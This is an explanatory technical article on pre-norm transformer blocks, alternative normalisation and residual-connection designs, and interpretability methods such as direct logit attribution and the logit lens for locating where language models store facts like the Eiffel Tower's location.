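# Pre-normalisation transformer blocks and where language models store facts

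## What does a transformer block compute?

A transformer is a neural network that keeps one vector (a list of numbers) for every word or word-piece of a text and revises those vectors in a series of similar steps called blocks. Almost every large language model is a transformer. The design was first used for machine translation and had two halves, one for the source sentence and one for its translation. Language models usually keep only the second half, the decoder, as Lin, Wang and colleagues (2021) explain in a survey of transformer variants. Given a stretch of text, such a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece.

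Training on large amounts of text also leaves factual knowledge in the model. Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", a reasonably good model continues with "Paris". The prompt does not contain that word, so the information must come from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. Finding which weights matter has proved hard, and much of the difficulty comes from how the blocks combine their results.

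### From text to vectors

A tokeniser first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. The two open models that OpenAI released in August 2025 have a vocabulary of 201,088 possible tokens, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An embedding matrix contains one learned row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model looks up the row for each token of the prompt.

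The model also needs information about word order. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model used in much of the research on factual recall, adds a second learned vector to each token's embedding based on the token's position. The gpt-oss models instead introduce position later, inside attention.

The resulting vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Every later step adds to the stream without changing its width. The width is 2,880 numbers in both gpt-oss models and 768 in GPT-2 Small, the version of GPT-2 that *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (2026) examines.

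### The two equations of a block

A block has two sublayers, an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. Write h for the residual vector at one position as it enters the block, h' for its value after attention and h'' for its value on leaving. Then

h' = h + Attn(Norm(h))

h'' = h' + FFN(Norm(h'))

Each sublayer works on a normalised copy of the vector, and the block adds the result to the original, which bypasses the sublayer along a skip connection. Attn also uses the normalised vectors at earlier positions, which the shorthand omits. This arrangement is called pre-norm. *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (Xiong, Yang and colleagues, 2020) sets it out step by step beside the older post-norm design, which normalises the sum after each addition. GPT-2 already used pre-norm, and *Transforming Rank* (2026) describes it as the canonical architecture today.

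Some models depart from the order above. GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model that also appears often in this research, computes both sublayers in parallel from the same h. The block still adds both outputs to the stream.

### Normalisation

Norm stands for one of two closely related operations. Ba, Kiros and Hinton introduced layer normalisation in *Layer Normalization* (2016) as a way to speed up training. It needs only the vector in hand, whereas the earlier method, batch normalisation, needed statistics from many training examples at once. For a vector v with d entries,

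LayerNorm(v) = γ · (v − μ) / σ + β

where μ is the mean of the entries and σ their standard deviation, the square root of the average of (v − μ)². The scale γ and the shift β are learned vectors that act entry by entry.

Zhang and Sennrich suspected that subtracting the mean contributed little. In *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) they dropped it:

RMSNorm(v) = γ · v / RMS(v)

with RMS(v) the square root of the average of v². Their models performed about as well as before and ran 7% to 64% faster. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists LLaMA, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the model families that now use RMSNorm.

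The vector (1, 2, 3, 6) illustrates the effect. Its entries have mean 3, and their deviations from the mean are −2, −1, 0 and 3. The squared deviations average 3.5, so the standard deviation is 1.87. The table sets γ to 1 and β to 0.

| Vector | Mean | Standard deviation | LayerNorm | RMS | RMSNorm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 3, 6) | 3 | 1.87 | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) | 3.54 | (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70) |
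| doubled: (2, 4, 6, 12) | 6 | 3.74 | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) | 7.07 | (0.28, 0.57, 0.85, 1.70) |
| plus 10: (11, 12, 13, 16) | 13 | 1.87 | (−1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60) | 13.13 | (0.84, 0.91, 0.99, 1.22) |

Doubling the residual vector changes neither LayerNorm's output nor RMSNorm's, so a sublayer receives information about the vector's direction but not its length. Adding the same constant to every entry changes RMSNorm's output but not LayerNorm's.

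The learned scale γ is unlikely to store facts. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, counted 80,640 scale weights in a Llama-style model with 1,028,065,024 parameters. They also point out that in a pre-norm model a matrix multiplication always follows the scaling, so one can fold γ into that matrix without changing the function. The scales do help training. At the same learning rate, a small model trained without them ended with a loss about 0.028 higher.

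### Attention moves information between positions

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, give the standard definitions. Let xᵢ be the normalised vector at position i. Three learned matrices turn it into a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The head scores how well the query at position i matches the key at position j:

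score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

where d is here the length of the key. A softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total, converts them into positive weights that sum to one. The head takes the average of the value vectors under those weights, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, maps the average back to the width of the residual stream.

In a language model, a mask gives zero weight to every position after i, so each token draws only on itself and earlier tokens. In the example prompt, the vector at "Tower" therefore cannot depend on the later words "is located in the city of". If the model retrieves anything about the Eiffel Tower at that position, it does so without access to the words that specify which property the prompt is about.

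But the prediction comes from the vector at the final "of". Only attention moves information between positions, so information about the tower must reach "of" through attention heads, either directly or via the tokens in between. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes heads as moving information, with the query and key matrices determining which positions a head reads from and the value and output matrices determining what it transfers. The paper also shows that the usual textbook description, concatenating the heads' results and multiplying by one large matrix, is equivalent to giving each head its own output matrix and adding the results.

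A single head transfers only a small part of a vector. In gpt-oss-120b, each of the 64 heads in a layer works with 64 dimensions, while the residual stream has 2,880.

### The feed-forward layer transforms each position separately

The second sublayer applies the same function at every position and has no access to the others:

FFN(x) = W₂ · f(W₁ · x + b₁) + b₂

The matrix W₁ expands the vector, typically to four times its width. The non-linear function f is then applied to each entry of the expanded vector. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. W₂ then reduces the result to the original width. Without f, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix, so the expansion would have no benefit.

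Each entry of the wide middle vector is a neuron. Its row of W₁ determines which inputs activate it, and its column of W₂ is the vector it adds to the stream when active. Researchers often call the row the neuron's key and the column its value, but these are different from the keys and values in attention.

Recent models use more complex versions of this pattern. Llama-style models add a third matrix whose output multiplies the neurons' activations. Each block in gpt-oss-120b has 128 alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router selects four of them for each token.

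### The residual stream as a sum

Since every sublayer only adds to the stream, the equations unroll. Write e for the embedding at a position, including the position vector if there is one, and aₗ and fₗ for what the attention and feed-forward layers of block l add there. After L blocks the residual vector is

h_final = e + a₁ + f₁ + a₂ + f₂ + … + a_L + f_L

The final vector is a sum of 25 terms in GPT-2 Small, which has 12 blocks, and 73 terms in gpt-oss-120b, which has 36. Elhage and colleagues made this decomposition central to the study of transformers. They treat the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, where anything a layer adds remains until a later layer cancels it.

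If each feed-forward layer has four neurons per dimension of the residual stream, the first 25 blocks of a 50-block model contain 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Different pieces of information therefore have to share directions.

The terms of the sum also depend on one another. Each sublayer computes its output from everything earlier sublayers added, so removing a₃ from a running model usually changes f₃ and every later term. The identity splits the final vector exactly, but it doesn't show which earlier terms caused which later ones.

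To get a prediction, the model normalises the final vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix with one row per vocabulary entry:

logits = W_out · Norm(h_final)

The logit of "Paris" is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector at "of". A final softmax turns the logits into probabilities, whose ratios depend only on the differences between logits. If the logit of "Paris" is 2 higher than that of "Rome", "Paris" is e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable.

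Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no blocks, in which h_final is just e. Such a model can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". For the Eiffel Tower prompt, its prediction would depend only on the word "of". The embedding term remains in the sum for a full-sized model, but the preference for Paris over other cities has to come from what the blocks add.

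### What counts as a fact

Researchers who study where language models store facts define a fact narrowly, as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). The format comes from knowledge graphs, which are databases that store information as links between named things. To test whether a model has stored a fact, researchers turn the subject and relation into a prompt and check whether the model predicts the object next.

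The most widely used collection of such tests is CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). They built it for experiments that rewrite a model's facts, so every record pairs a true object with a false one of the same type. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects, with an average of 645 records per relation. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) reports that CounterFact draws on ParaRel, an earlier set of paraphrased prompts, and Wikidata, a public knowledge graph.

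A record with the Eiffel Tower as subject, Paris as the true object and Rome as the false one would contain the basic prompt, two paraphrases, ten neighbourhood prompts about other subjects that share the true object, such as the Louvre, and three openings for longer passages. After an edit that changes the tower's location to Rome, the model should complete the paraphrases with "Rome" but still place the Louvre in Paris. Meng and colleagues describe this on their paper's project page as the difference between knowing a fact and saying it, since a model that merely repeats a new sentence will fail on other wordings.

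An edit succeeds if it makes the false object more probable than the true one. The unedited GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, already assigns the false object a higher probability in 22.2% of records, so the dataset includes many facts that the model never learned. CounterFact is still in use. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) made 500 of its edits in Google's Gemma-2-2B, and their worked example moves the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome.

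The definition excludes logical, spatial and numerical knowledge, which Meng and colleagues did not study. They also treat facts as one-directional, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" are separate associations, and changing both takes two edits.

### Storage, recall and editability

"Where is the fact?" can mean at least three things. Storage is about which weights would have to be different for the model never to have learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. Recall is about where the information that leads to "Paris" appears in the residual stream during a single run of the model, that is, at which token and after which block. Editability is about which weights one can change so that the model answers "Rome" across paraphrases but still places the Louvre in Paris.

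Meng and colleagues studied recall by intervening on the vectors of a running model and, in separate experiments, studied storage by intervening on its weights. An answer to one question may not settle the others, because the stream is additive. Suppose the vector at "Tower" after block 15 is decisive for the answer. Block 15 may have supplied the information, or block 6 may have added it and the stream carried it along unchanged.

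Similarly, an edit can change a model's answer without changing the weights that produced the original one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that several middle blocks together put "Paris" 6 logits ahead of "Rome", and that someone alters a later block so that it contributes 8 logits in favour of "Rome". The model now answers "Rome", although the middle blocks are unchanged. *Factual Association*, a set of course notes by Kowshik and Feucht (2024), summarises a study in which Hase and colleagues found that knowing where experiments locate recall does not help in choosing the best layer to edit.

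## Why is normalisation placed before each sublayer?

The original transformer of 2017 normalised after each addition. In the notation of the previous section, its post-norm block computes

h' = Norm(h + Attn(h))

h'' = Norm(h' + FFN(h'))

whereas a pre-norm block normalises only the copy that each sublayer reads, as in h' = h + Attn(Norm(h)).

As Chen and Wei (2026) point out in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, sublayers receive normalised input in both designs, because a post-norm sublayer takes its input from the previous normalisation. The designs differ in the skip connection. A pre-norm block adds the sublayer's output to h without rescaling h, while a post-norm block rescales the whole sum after every addition, including everything that earlier sublayers contributed.

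Suppose each sublayer's output is as long as the residual stream and at right angles to it. Their sum is then √2 times as long as the stream was, and post-norm divides it by √2 to restore the length. A vector that an early sublayer added shrinks by that factor at every later sublayer, and after ten of them it has 1/32 of its original length. In a pre-norm model the same vector keeps its length to the end, but the stream's total length is uncontrolled, so the model needs one more normalisation before the output matrix.

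### Gradients and warm-up

The gradient of a weight measures how much the model's prediction error would change if the weight changed slightly. Training moves each weight against its gradient, and the learning rate sets the size of the steps. Post-norm transformers needed a warm-up, in which the learning rate started near zero and rose linearly over the first few thousand steps. The warm-up slowed training and added settings to tune.

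Xiong and colleagues looked for the reason in the gradients of a freshly initialised model. For a model with L blocks of width d, they bounded the gradient of W₂ in the last feed-forward layer:

post-norm: at most of order d · √(ln d)

pre-norm: at most of order d · √(ln d / L)

The pre-norm bound is inversely proportional to the square root of depth, so it halves when the number of blocks quadruples, while the post-norm bound does not depend on depth. The difference comes from the length of the vector that enters the last normalisation. A small change alters the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one, so the derivative of layer normalisation is inversely proportional to the length of its input. In post-norm, the expected squared length of that input is 1.5d at any depth. In pre-norm, the stream has accumulated the outputs of all L blocks, and its expected squared length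 is between (1 + L/2)d and (1 + 3L/2)d.

The proof assumes a single attention head that averages all positions equally, square weight matrices and random Gaussian inputs. Measurements on ordinary translation models matched its result. As the encoder and decoder grew from 6 to 14 layers each, the gradient norm stayed near 1.6 in post-norm models and fell in pre-norm models.

Xiong and colleagues then trained models to translate German into English on about 153,000 sentence pairs and scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. Post-norm scored about 34 with a warm-up of 4,000 steps and 8.45 without one. With a warm-up of 500 steps, it scored 31.16 at one learning rate and 2.77 at twice that rate. Pre-norm scored about 34 with no warm-up, and its ninth checkpoint was nearly as good as post-norm's fifteenth. Pre-norm also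 sped up the training of BERT, an early language model from Google, by about 40%.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers*, agreed that pre-norm was more stable but disputed that gradients were the root cause of post-norm's instability. In their analysis, gradients fade on the way back to the input only in post-norm decoders. When they removed the fading by combining an 18-layer post-norm encoder with an 18-layer pre-norm decoder, training still diverged. They also noted that Adam, the usual optimiser, adjusts each weight's step for the recent size of its gradients, which already evens out most of the imbalance between layers.

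One proposed explanation is that post-norm amplifies small weight changes more than pre-norm does. Each training step changes all the weights a little, and the resulting disturbances add up over the N sublayers. Each sublayer contributes to the total in proportion to its share of the stream's variance at that point. In pre-norm the i-th sublayer supplies about 1/i of the variance, so the total disturbance grows like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is roughly the logarithm of N. In post-norm each sublayer's share is constant, so the total grows like N. Going from 24 to 96 sublayers raises the pre-norm sum from 3.8 to 5.1 but quadruples the post-norm one. The disturbances from random weight changes followed this pattern almost exactly (R² = 0.99), while those from real Adam updates followed it less closely (R² = 0.75).

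Both competing accounts hold that pre-norm is stable because each new output is small relative to what the residual stream has already accumulated. Liu and colleagues saw that this could also be a weakness. In a search over 15 training settings, pre-norm converged every time and post-norm diverged in 7, but post-norm gave the better model in 7 of the 8 settings where it converged.

### A longer stream turns less

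Because normalisation removes the stream's length, an update affects later sublayers only by changing the stream's direction. An update of length 1 at right angles to a stream of length R turns it by arctan(1/R), which is 5.7 degrees when R is 10 and 0.57 degrees when R is 100. To turn the longer stream by 5.7 degrees, a sublayer would need an output of length 10, which would lengthen the stream further.

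At initialisation, the stream's squared length increases only linearly with depth. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tracked models with 1.5 billion parameters over their first 6.3 billion tokens of training. The variance of the pre-norm stream initially grew roughly linearly with depth, but this growth became exponential during training. The variance of the post-norm stream stayed nearly constant.

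*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (Kan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why outputs can grow large in pre-norm transformers. It treats training as a control problem in which each sublayer steers the vector towards a target. Nothing in the pre-norm version of the problem penalises arbitrarily large outputs. Weight decay, the standard practice of pulling weights towards zero, bounds the outputs, but the bound grows exponentially with depth. Since this is an upper bound, actual growth can be slower, and other researchers describe the growth they observe as slower than exponential.

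Making the stream longer from the start does not help. In *SiameseNorm*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) normalised the embeddings of a 1.3-billion-parameter pre-norm model, which raised their length from about 2 to about 45. The stream's length then changed less across the early layers, but perplexity rose by 0.4. (Perplexity is a measure of prediction error, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among.) This fits the geometry, because the first updates turn a stream of length 45 much less than they turn a shorter one.

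### The curse of depth

If late updates barely change the direction of the residual stream, late layers should contribute little. Sun and colleagues named this the "curse of depth" in 2025. Muhtar, Song and colleagues tested it in *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) by training pre-norm models that differed only in their number of layers. They replaced each layer in turn with its best linear approximation and counted the layer as effective if this raised the model's loss by more than 10%.

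| Layers | Parameters | Effective layers | Low-effectiveness layers | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 900 million | 12 | 0 | 13.72 |
| 16 | 1.2 billion | 13 | 3 | 13.65 |
| 24 | 1.7 billion | 15 | 9 | 13.53 |
| 32 | 2.3 billion | 18 | 14 | 13.47 |

The largest model had 20 more layers than the smallest, but only six more effective layers. Skipping a layer or swapping two also did less damage, on average, in deeper models. The derivative of a late block's output with respect to its input was close to the identity matrix, so the block passed its input on nearly unchanged.

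The deepest model was still the best of the four, so its extra layers were not useless. The test would also count a layer as ineffective if it added something important by a nearly linear rule, because the replacement would reproduce that contribution.

Muhtar and colleagues found that several common practices reduce the growth of the stream's variance: stronger weight decay, longer training texts, attention heads that share keys and values, and feed-forward layers divided into experts. A 32-layer model that combined them scored 4.6 points higher on downstream tasks than one trained without them. Their mathematical argument uses a simplified network rather than a real transformer, so the evidence comes mostly from the experiments.

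### Massive activations

Growth can also concentrate in a few entries of the stream, producing very large values called massive activations. Kim and colleagues, summarising earlier work, explain that skip connections carry these values through later blocks and that the values behave like a fixed bias.

When one entry of a vector spikes, normalisation shrinks the others. RMSNorm, with its scale set to 1, leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged but turns (1, 1, 1, 100) into (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2.00). The first three entries have not changed in the stream, but the next sublayer receives them at a fiftieth of their size. Its weights can compensate if the spike is always there, which is one reason a constant spike does less harm than this example suggests.

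Large values can also destabilise training. They can exceed the range of the low-precision number formats that modern hardware uses. The gradient of W₂ in a pre-norm model is also proportional to the activations of the feed-forward layer's neurons, so a spike in those activations produces a large update to W₂.

### Normalising the output as well

Kim and colleagues studied a third placement, which they named Peri-LN:

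h' = h + Norm(Attn(Norm(h)))

h'' = h' + Norm(FFN(Norm(h')))

It also normalises the embeddings and the final vector. The skip connection has no normalisation, so the stream is still an exact sum, but the second Norm fixes the size of each update up to a learned scale. If each update has length 1 and is at right angles to the stream, then, ignoring the embedding, the stream has length 10 after 100 updates, and the next update still turns it by 5.7 degrees.

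The output normalisation also dampens the gradient, because the second Norm divides by the length of the feed-forward layer's output, which grows when the neurons' activations spike. Kan and colleagues proved that the average size of the entries in a Peri-LN stream grows at most linearly with depth.

Kim and colleagues trained all three designs at three sizes, each on 30 billion tokens with five random seeds. The table gives average accuracy on five multiple-choice benchmarks.

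| Parameters, without embeddings | Post-norm | Pre-norm | Peri-LN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 42.5 | 49.7 | 51.6 |
| 1.5 billion | 45.5 | 53.7 | 56.6 |
| 3.2 billion | 46.5 | 56.7 | 58.6 |

With Peri-LN, scores also varied less than half as much between seeds as with the other designs. The averages exclude runs that diverged, most of which were pre-norm, so they do not show the full difference in reliability.

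Peri-LN may improve accuracy mainly where pre-norm training is close to unstable, as it was in several of the runs by Kim and colleagues. Li and colleagues found no gain over pre-norm in models with 1.3 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens at three learning rates. None of these runs diverged. At the lowest rate, pre-norm had a perplexity of 11.21 and Peri-LN 11.25. The two methods tied at both higher rates, with a perplexity of 10.84 at one and 10.89 at the other.

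### The case for post-norm in 2026

Post-norm keeps the residual stream from growing, and two groups returned to it in 2026. Chen and Wei, at ByteDance, first worked out why deep post-norm models fail. The gradient shrinks by a factor of about √2 at each sublayer as it travels back along the skip connection. After 64 sublayers it has fallen to about 2⁻³² of its original size, or about one part in four billion.

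Their design, KEEL, multiplies the skip connection by a constant α before the addition and normalises the sublayer's input a second time:

h' = Norm(α · h + Attn(Norm(h)))

The feed-forward sublayer follows the same rule. Chen and Wei set α to the total number of sublayers. Each sublayer then multiplies the gradient by α/√(α² + 1), so 99% of it remains after 64 sublayers, but each update starts out small. In a model with 64 sublayers, a sublayer output as long as the stream turns the stream by only 0.9 degrees. This angle is the same in every sublayer, whereas in a pre-norm model it keeps falling with depth.

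The comparison with pre-norm used 250 billion training tokens and 14 benchmarks. Chen and Wei count attention and feed-forward layers separately, so their deepest model, with 1,024 layers, has 512 ordinary blocks.

| Sublayers | Pre-norm average | KEEL average |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 37.9 | 39.6 |
| 128 | 45.3 | 46.5 |
| 512 | 54.3 | 58.1 |
| 1,024 | 57.9 | 60.9 |

The largest gains are at depths that few language models approach. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, has 72 sublayers, close to the depth in the top row. KEEL was also stable at higher learning rates, and at 1,024 sublayers the researchers trained it at a rate that made pre-norm unstable. Part of the difference at that depth may therefore come from the learning rate, although training stably at a higher rate is also an advantage of KEEL.

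Li and colleagues argue that a single stream cannot combine the advantages of both placements, since the skip connection either passes through a normalisation or does not. SiameseNorm therefore keeps two streams, X and Y, which both start as the embedding. At each sublayer F the model computes

O = F(X + Norm(Y))

X ← Norm(X + O)

Y ← Y + O

X follows the post-norm rule and Y follows the pre-norm rule. Both receive the same output O from the same weights. After the last sublayer, the model adds X to a normalised copy of Y. The full version also normalises the combined input once more and gives O less weight in X as depth increases. Together, these changes add less than 0.1% to the parameters and the computation.

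At 1.3 billion parameters and the middle of three learning rates, SiameseNorm reached a perplexity of 10.43, compared with 10.84 for pre-norm, while post-norm diverged. SiameseNorm also did better at the other two rates. In a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, it lowered perplexity from 7.92 to 7.76 and raised average accuracy on seven tasks from 61.3 to 63.1. About three quarters of the accuracy gain came from one arithmetic test, where the score rose from 48.6 to 58.2, so the perplexity results are better evidence of a general improvement.

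### Several parallel streams

A different line of work changes the skip connection itself. Hyper-connections, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, replace the single stream with n parallel ones, usually four. Stack them as the rows of a matrix X. A sublayer F, including its input normalisation, then updates them by

X ← B · X + C · F(A · X)

A contains n weights that combine the streams into one input vector of ordinary width. C contains n weights that set how much of the output goes to each stream, and B is an n × n matrix that mixes the streams. The model computes all three partly from fixed learned values and partly from the current X, so they vary from token to token. Attention and feed-forward layers keep their usual size, and the extra computation is small.

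B is the weak point because a contribution from an early sublayer passes through every later B, so small increases compound. If each B increases the streams by a fifth, 44 of them in a row multiply the signal by about 3,000. In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) measured peaks of that size in a 27-billion-parameter model with unconstrained hyper-connections, and the model's loss jumped after about 12,000 training steps. But B's mixing also provides most of the benefit. In their tests, B alone accounted for 0.022 of the total loss reduction of 0.027.

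Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) make B doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. Suppose two streams have the values 10 and 2 in some dimension, and B gives 0.9 of the weight to a stream's own value and 0.1 to the other's. The new values are 9.2 and 2.8. The streams have exchanged information, but their total is still 12. A doubly stochastic matrix never increases the overall length of X, and the product of any number of these matrices is also doubly stochastic. With a single stream, B can only be the number 1, which gives the ordinary skip connection.

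To make B close to doubly stochastic, the model exponentiates the raw entries so that all are positive, then rescales the columns and rows in turn to sum to 1, stopping after 20 rounds. The largest amplification across the whole 27-billion-parameter model fell from about 3,000 to 1.6.

Compared with an ordinary pre-norm model of the same size, mHC lowered the final training loss by 0.021 and improved scores on all eight benchmarks that Xie and colleagues report. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the score rose from 54.3 to 57.6. Training took 6.7% longer. DeepSeek (2026) has since used mHC in both of its V4 models, V4-Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) and V4-Flash (284 billion).

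### Attention over earlier layers

Attention Residuals, from the developers of the Kimi models, do away with the running sum. Write v₀ for the embedding and vᵢ for the output of the i-th sublayer. A pre-norm sublayer receives the sum of all earlier v's, each with weight 1. With Attention Residuals, sublayer l receives a weighted average:

input to sublayer l = α₀ · v₀ + α₁ · v₁ + … + α₍ₗ₋₁₎ · v₍ₗ₋₁₎

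Each sublayer has one learned vector w. The score of an earlier output vᵢ is the dot product of w with the normalised vᵢ, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. If the embedding has a score of 2 and two later outputs have scores of 0, their weights are 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Attention heads perform the same operation over token positions instead of depth. Because the weights sum to 1, adding layers does not in itself make the input grow, and a late sublayer can still draw mainly on an early output.

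The model has to store every earlier output, which takes a lot of memory. A version that uses less memory divides the sublayers into about eight groups, adds up the outputs within each group as usual, and applies the weights to the group totals.

Two papers from 2026 compare Attention Residuals with mHC. Each proposes a third design, so neither has an obvious reason to favour one of the two. González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues (2026), in *Depth Memory*, tuned the learning rate separately for each method. At 1.5 billion parameters, validation perplexity was 9.48 for pre-norm, 9.25 for mHC and 9.26 for the grouped version of Attention Residuals. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stream Attention Residuals*, trained larger models, with 18 billion parameters divided into experts. The final training loss was 1.799 with ordinary skip connections, 1.776 with mHC and 1.769 with Attention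 Residuals. They estimated that ordinary skip connections need 1.30 times as much computation as mHC, and 1.35 times as much as Attention Residuals, to reach a given loss.

The two replacements consistently improve on plain pre-norm in these tests, but the difference between them is too small to rank them. Both papers report even lower loss or perplexity for their own designs, so how best to combine the outputs of earlier layers remains an open question.

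### What current open models use

Pre-norm is still the usual choice, but several recent open model families have moved away from it. Kan and colleagues classify Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 as Peri-LN models. Qin and colleagues report that Kimi K3, which has more than a trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals.

| Design | What happens to a sublayer's output | Models |
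|---|---|---|
| Post-norm | The block adds it, then normalises the sum | Original transformer, BERT |
| Pre-norm | The block adds it unchanged | GPT-2, Llama 3, gpt-oss |
| Peri-LN | The block normalises it, then adds it | Gemma 2, Gemma 3, OLMo 2 |
| mHC | The block distributes it over several streams, which later blocks mix | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
| Attention Residuals | Later sublayers weight it individually or as part of a group | Kimi K3 |

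GPT-2 and GPT-J add each sublayer's output to a single stream with a weight of 1. In DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, the weights are learned and differ between tokens, so interpretability tools made for a single stream need to be adapted for these models.

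## How can one layer's contribution be read from the residual stream?

A pre-norm model's final residual vector is a sum, so researchers can calculate how far each term favours "Paris" over "Rome". The last normalisation complicates this because it divides the sum by the sum's own size.

### Direct logit attribution

Take a model with RMSNorm and write r for the divisor, RMS(h_final). Let w be the output matrix's row for "Paris" minus its row for "Rome", with each entry multiplied by the matching entry of the scale γ. The difference between the two logits is then

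logit(Paris) − logit(Rome) = w · h_final / r

= (w · e + w · a₁ + w · f₁ + … + w · a_L + w · f_L) / r

Each term in the bracket comes from the embedding or from one sublayer, but r depends on all of them. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds r at its value from the actual run. Each term then has its own score, such as w · f₅ / r, and the scores add up exactly to the logit difference. This method is called direct logit attribution. It also works for smaller parts, because an attention layer's output is a sum over heads and a feed-forward layer's output is a sum over neurons.

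Including γ in w is an example of folding, which moves part of a normalisation into the next matrix. If γ is (2, 1) and the output row for a token is (3, 4), the folded row is (6, 4), and the logit is the same. Subtracting the mean in LayerNorm is linear, so a matrix can absorb it too, and the shift β becomes a constant added to each logit. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* that only the division cannot be folded, because the divisor changes with every input.

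The scores measure only what a sublayer adds directly to the answer and exclude its effect through later sublayers. The sum also contains only what sublayers added at the final token position. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, a feed-forward layer's output at "Tower" is not a term in the sum for "of", however much it contributes to the answer. If an attention head carries that information to "of", it counts towards the head's score. A high score for a head is therefore weak evidence that the head stores the fact.

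Large scores can also cancel each other out. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) split predictions into the contributions of single neurons and single channels of attention heads. Across 18 models, the contributions against the predicted token had a median total of seven times the net result, so a net of 1 would come from about 8 in favour and 7 against.

The number of components that account for a prediction therefore depends on how contributions are measured. It was between 3,000 and 200,000 when measured against the total size of all contributions, but only dozens when measured against the net. In a model with GPT-2 Small's architecture, 53 components supplied 90% of the net. Using the net means choosing to treat the many contributions that cancel as irrelevant, but a further test supports that choice. Oskin kept only eight components at the predicting position, set the others there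 to zero, and still got the same token. Eight random components never produced it in 115 attempts. The test left other positions unchanged, so it shows little about how the information reached the predicting position.

### The logit lens

The logit lens, in use since 2020, decodes the stream before the model has finished. It applies the final normalisation and output matrix to the vector hₗ that leaves block l:

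lens logits = W_out · Norm(hₗ)

Direct logit attribution scores one addition to the stream, while the logit lens scores everything accumulated so far. Early blocks often give vague or unrelated tokens, and later ones converge on the model's answer.

Each lens reading has its own divisor, so the change from one reading to the next is not the score of the block in between. Suppose "Paris" has a lead of 4 in the stream before division, and the divisor is 1. The next block adds 2 to that lead but also lengthens the stream, so the divisor becomes 2. The reading falls from 4 to 6/2 = 3, even though the block increased the lead.

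*PatchLens* (2026) explains that a token that leads at layer 10 may disappear later, and that the model may rely on information that never shows up as a leading token. The lens also assumes that intermediate vectors have the format that the output matrix expects. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this assumption a critical limitation and adds that the lens gives correlational evidence, since it changes nothing in the model.

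The format assumption fails badly in some models. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens gave no plausible predictions for the open model families BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens partly avoids this problem because it is trained to translate intermediate vectors into the output format.

Oskin found a related problem when comparing what components in the middle of a model write with what later components respond to. Using the output matrix to describe the writing component gave a correlation of −0.02. Describing both components in terms of the reading component's own layer raised the correlation to 0.28. So even if "Paris" is missing from an early lens reading, the model may have retrieved the fact in another format.

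### When the divisor changes

Attribution leaves the model unchanged. In a knockout, also called an ablation, researchers instead remove a component's output and measure the change in the answer. The two methods can disagree even when the removal doesn't change any later layer's output.

Suppose three sublayers add 2, 6 and −1 to the score of "Paris" over "Rome", and the divisor is 2. The logit difference is 7 / 2 = 3.5. If removing the second sublayer lowers the divisor to 1, the logit difference becomes (2 − 1) / 1 = 1.

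| Sublayer | Adds before division | Score in the intact model | Score after the knockout |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Second | 6 | 3 | removed |
| Third | −1 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Total | 7 | 3.5 | 1 |

Based on the second sublayer's score of 3, the difference should fall to 0.5, but it falls only to 1. The first sublayer's score has doubled because the smaller divisor magnifies its unchanged output. This could be mistaken for the first sublayer compensating.

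Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derived the general rule. If D is the original logit difference, c the change in the removed component's own score, and r′ the new divisor, then

change in D = (r / r′ − 1) · D + (r / r′) · c

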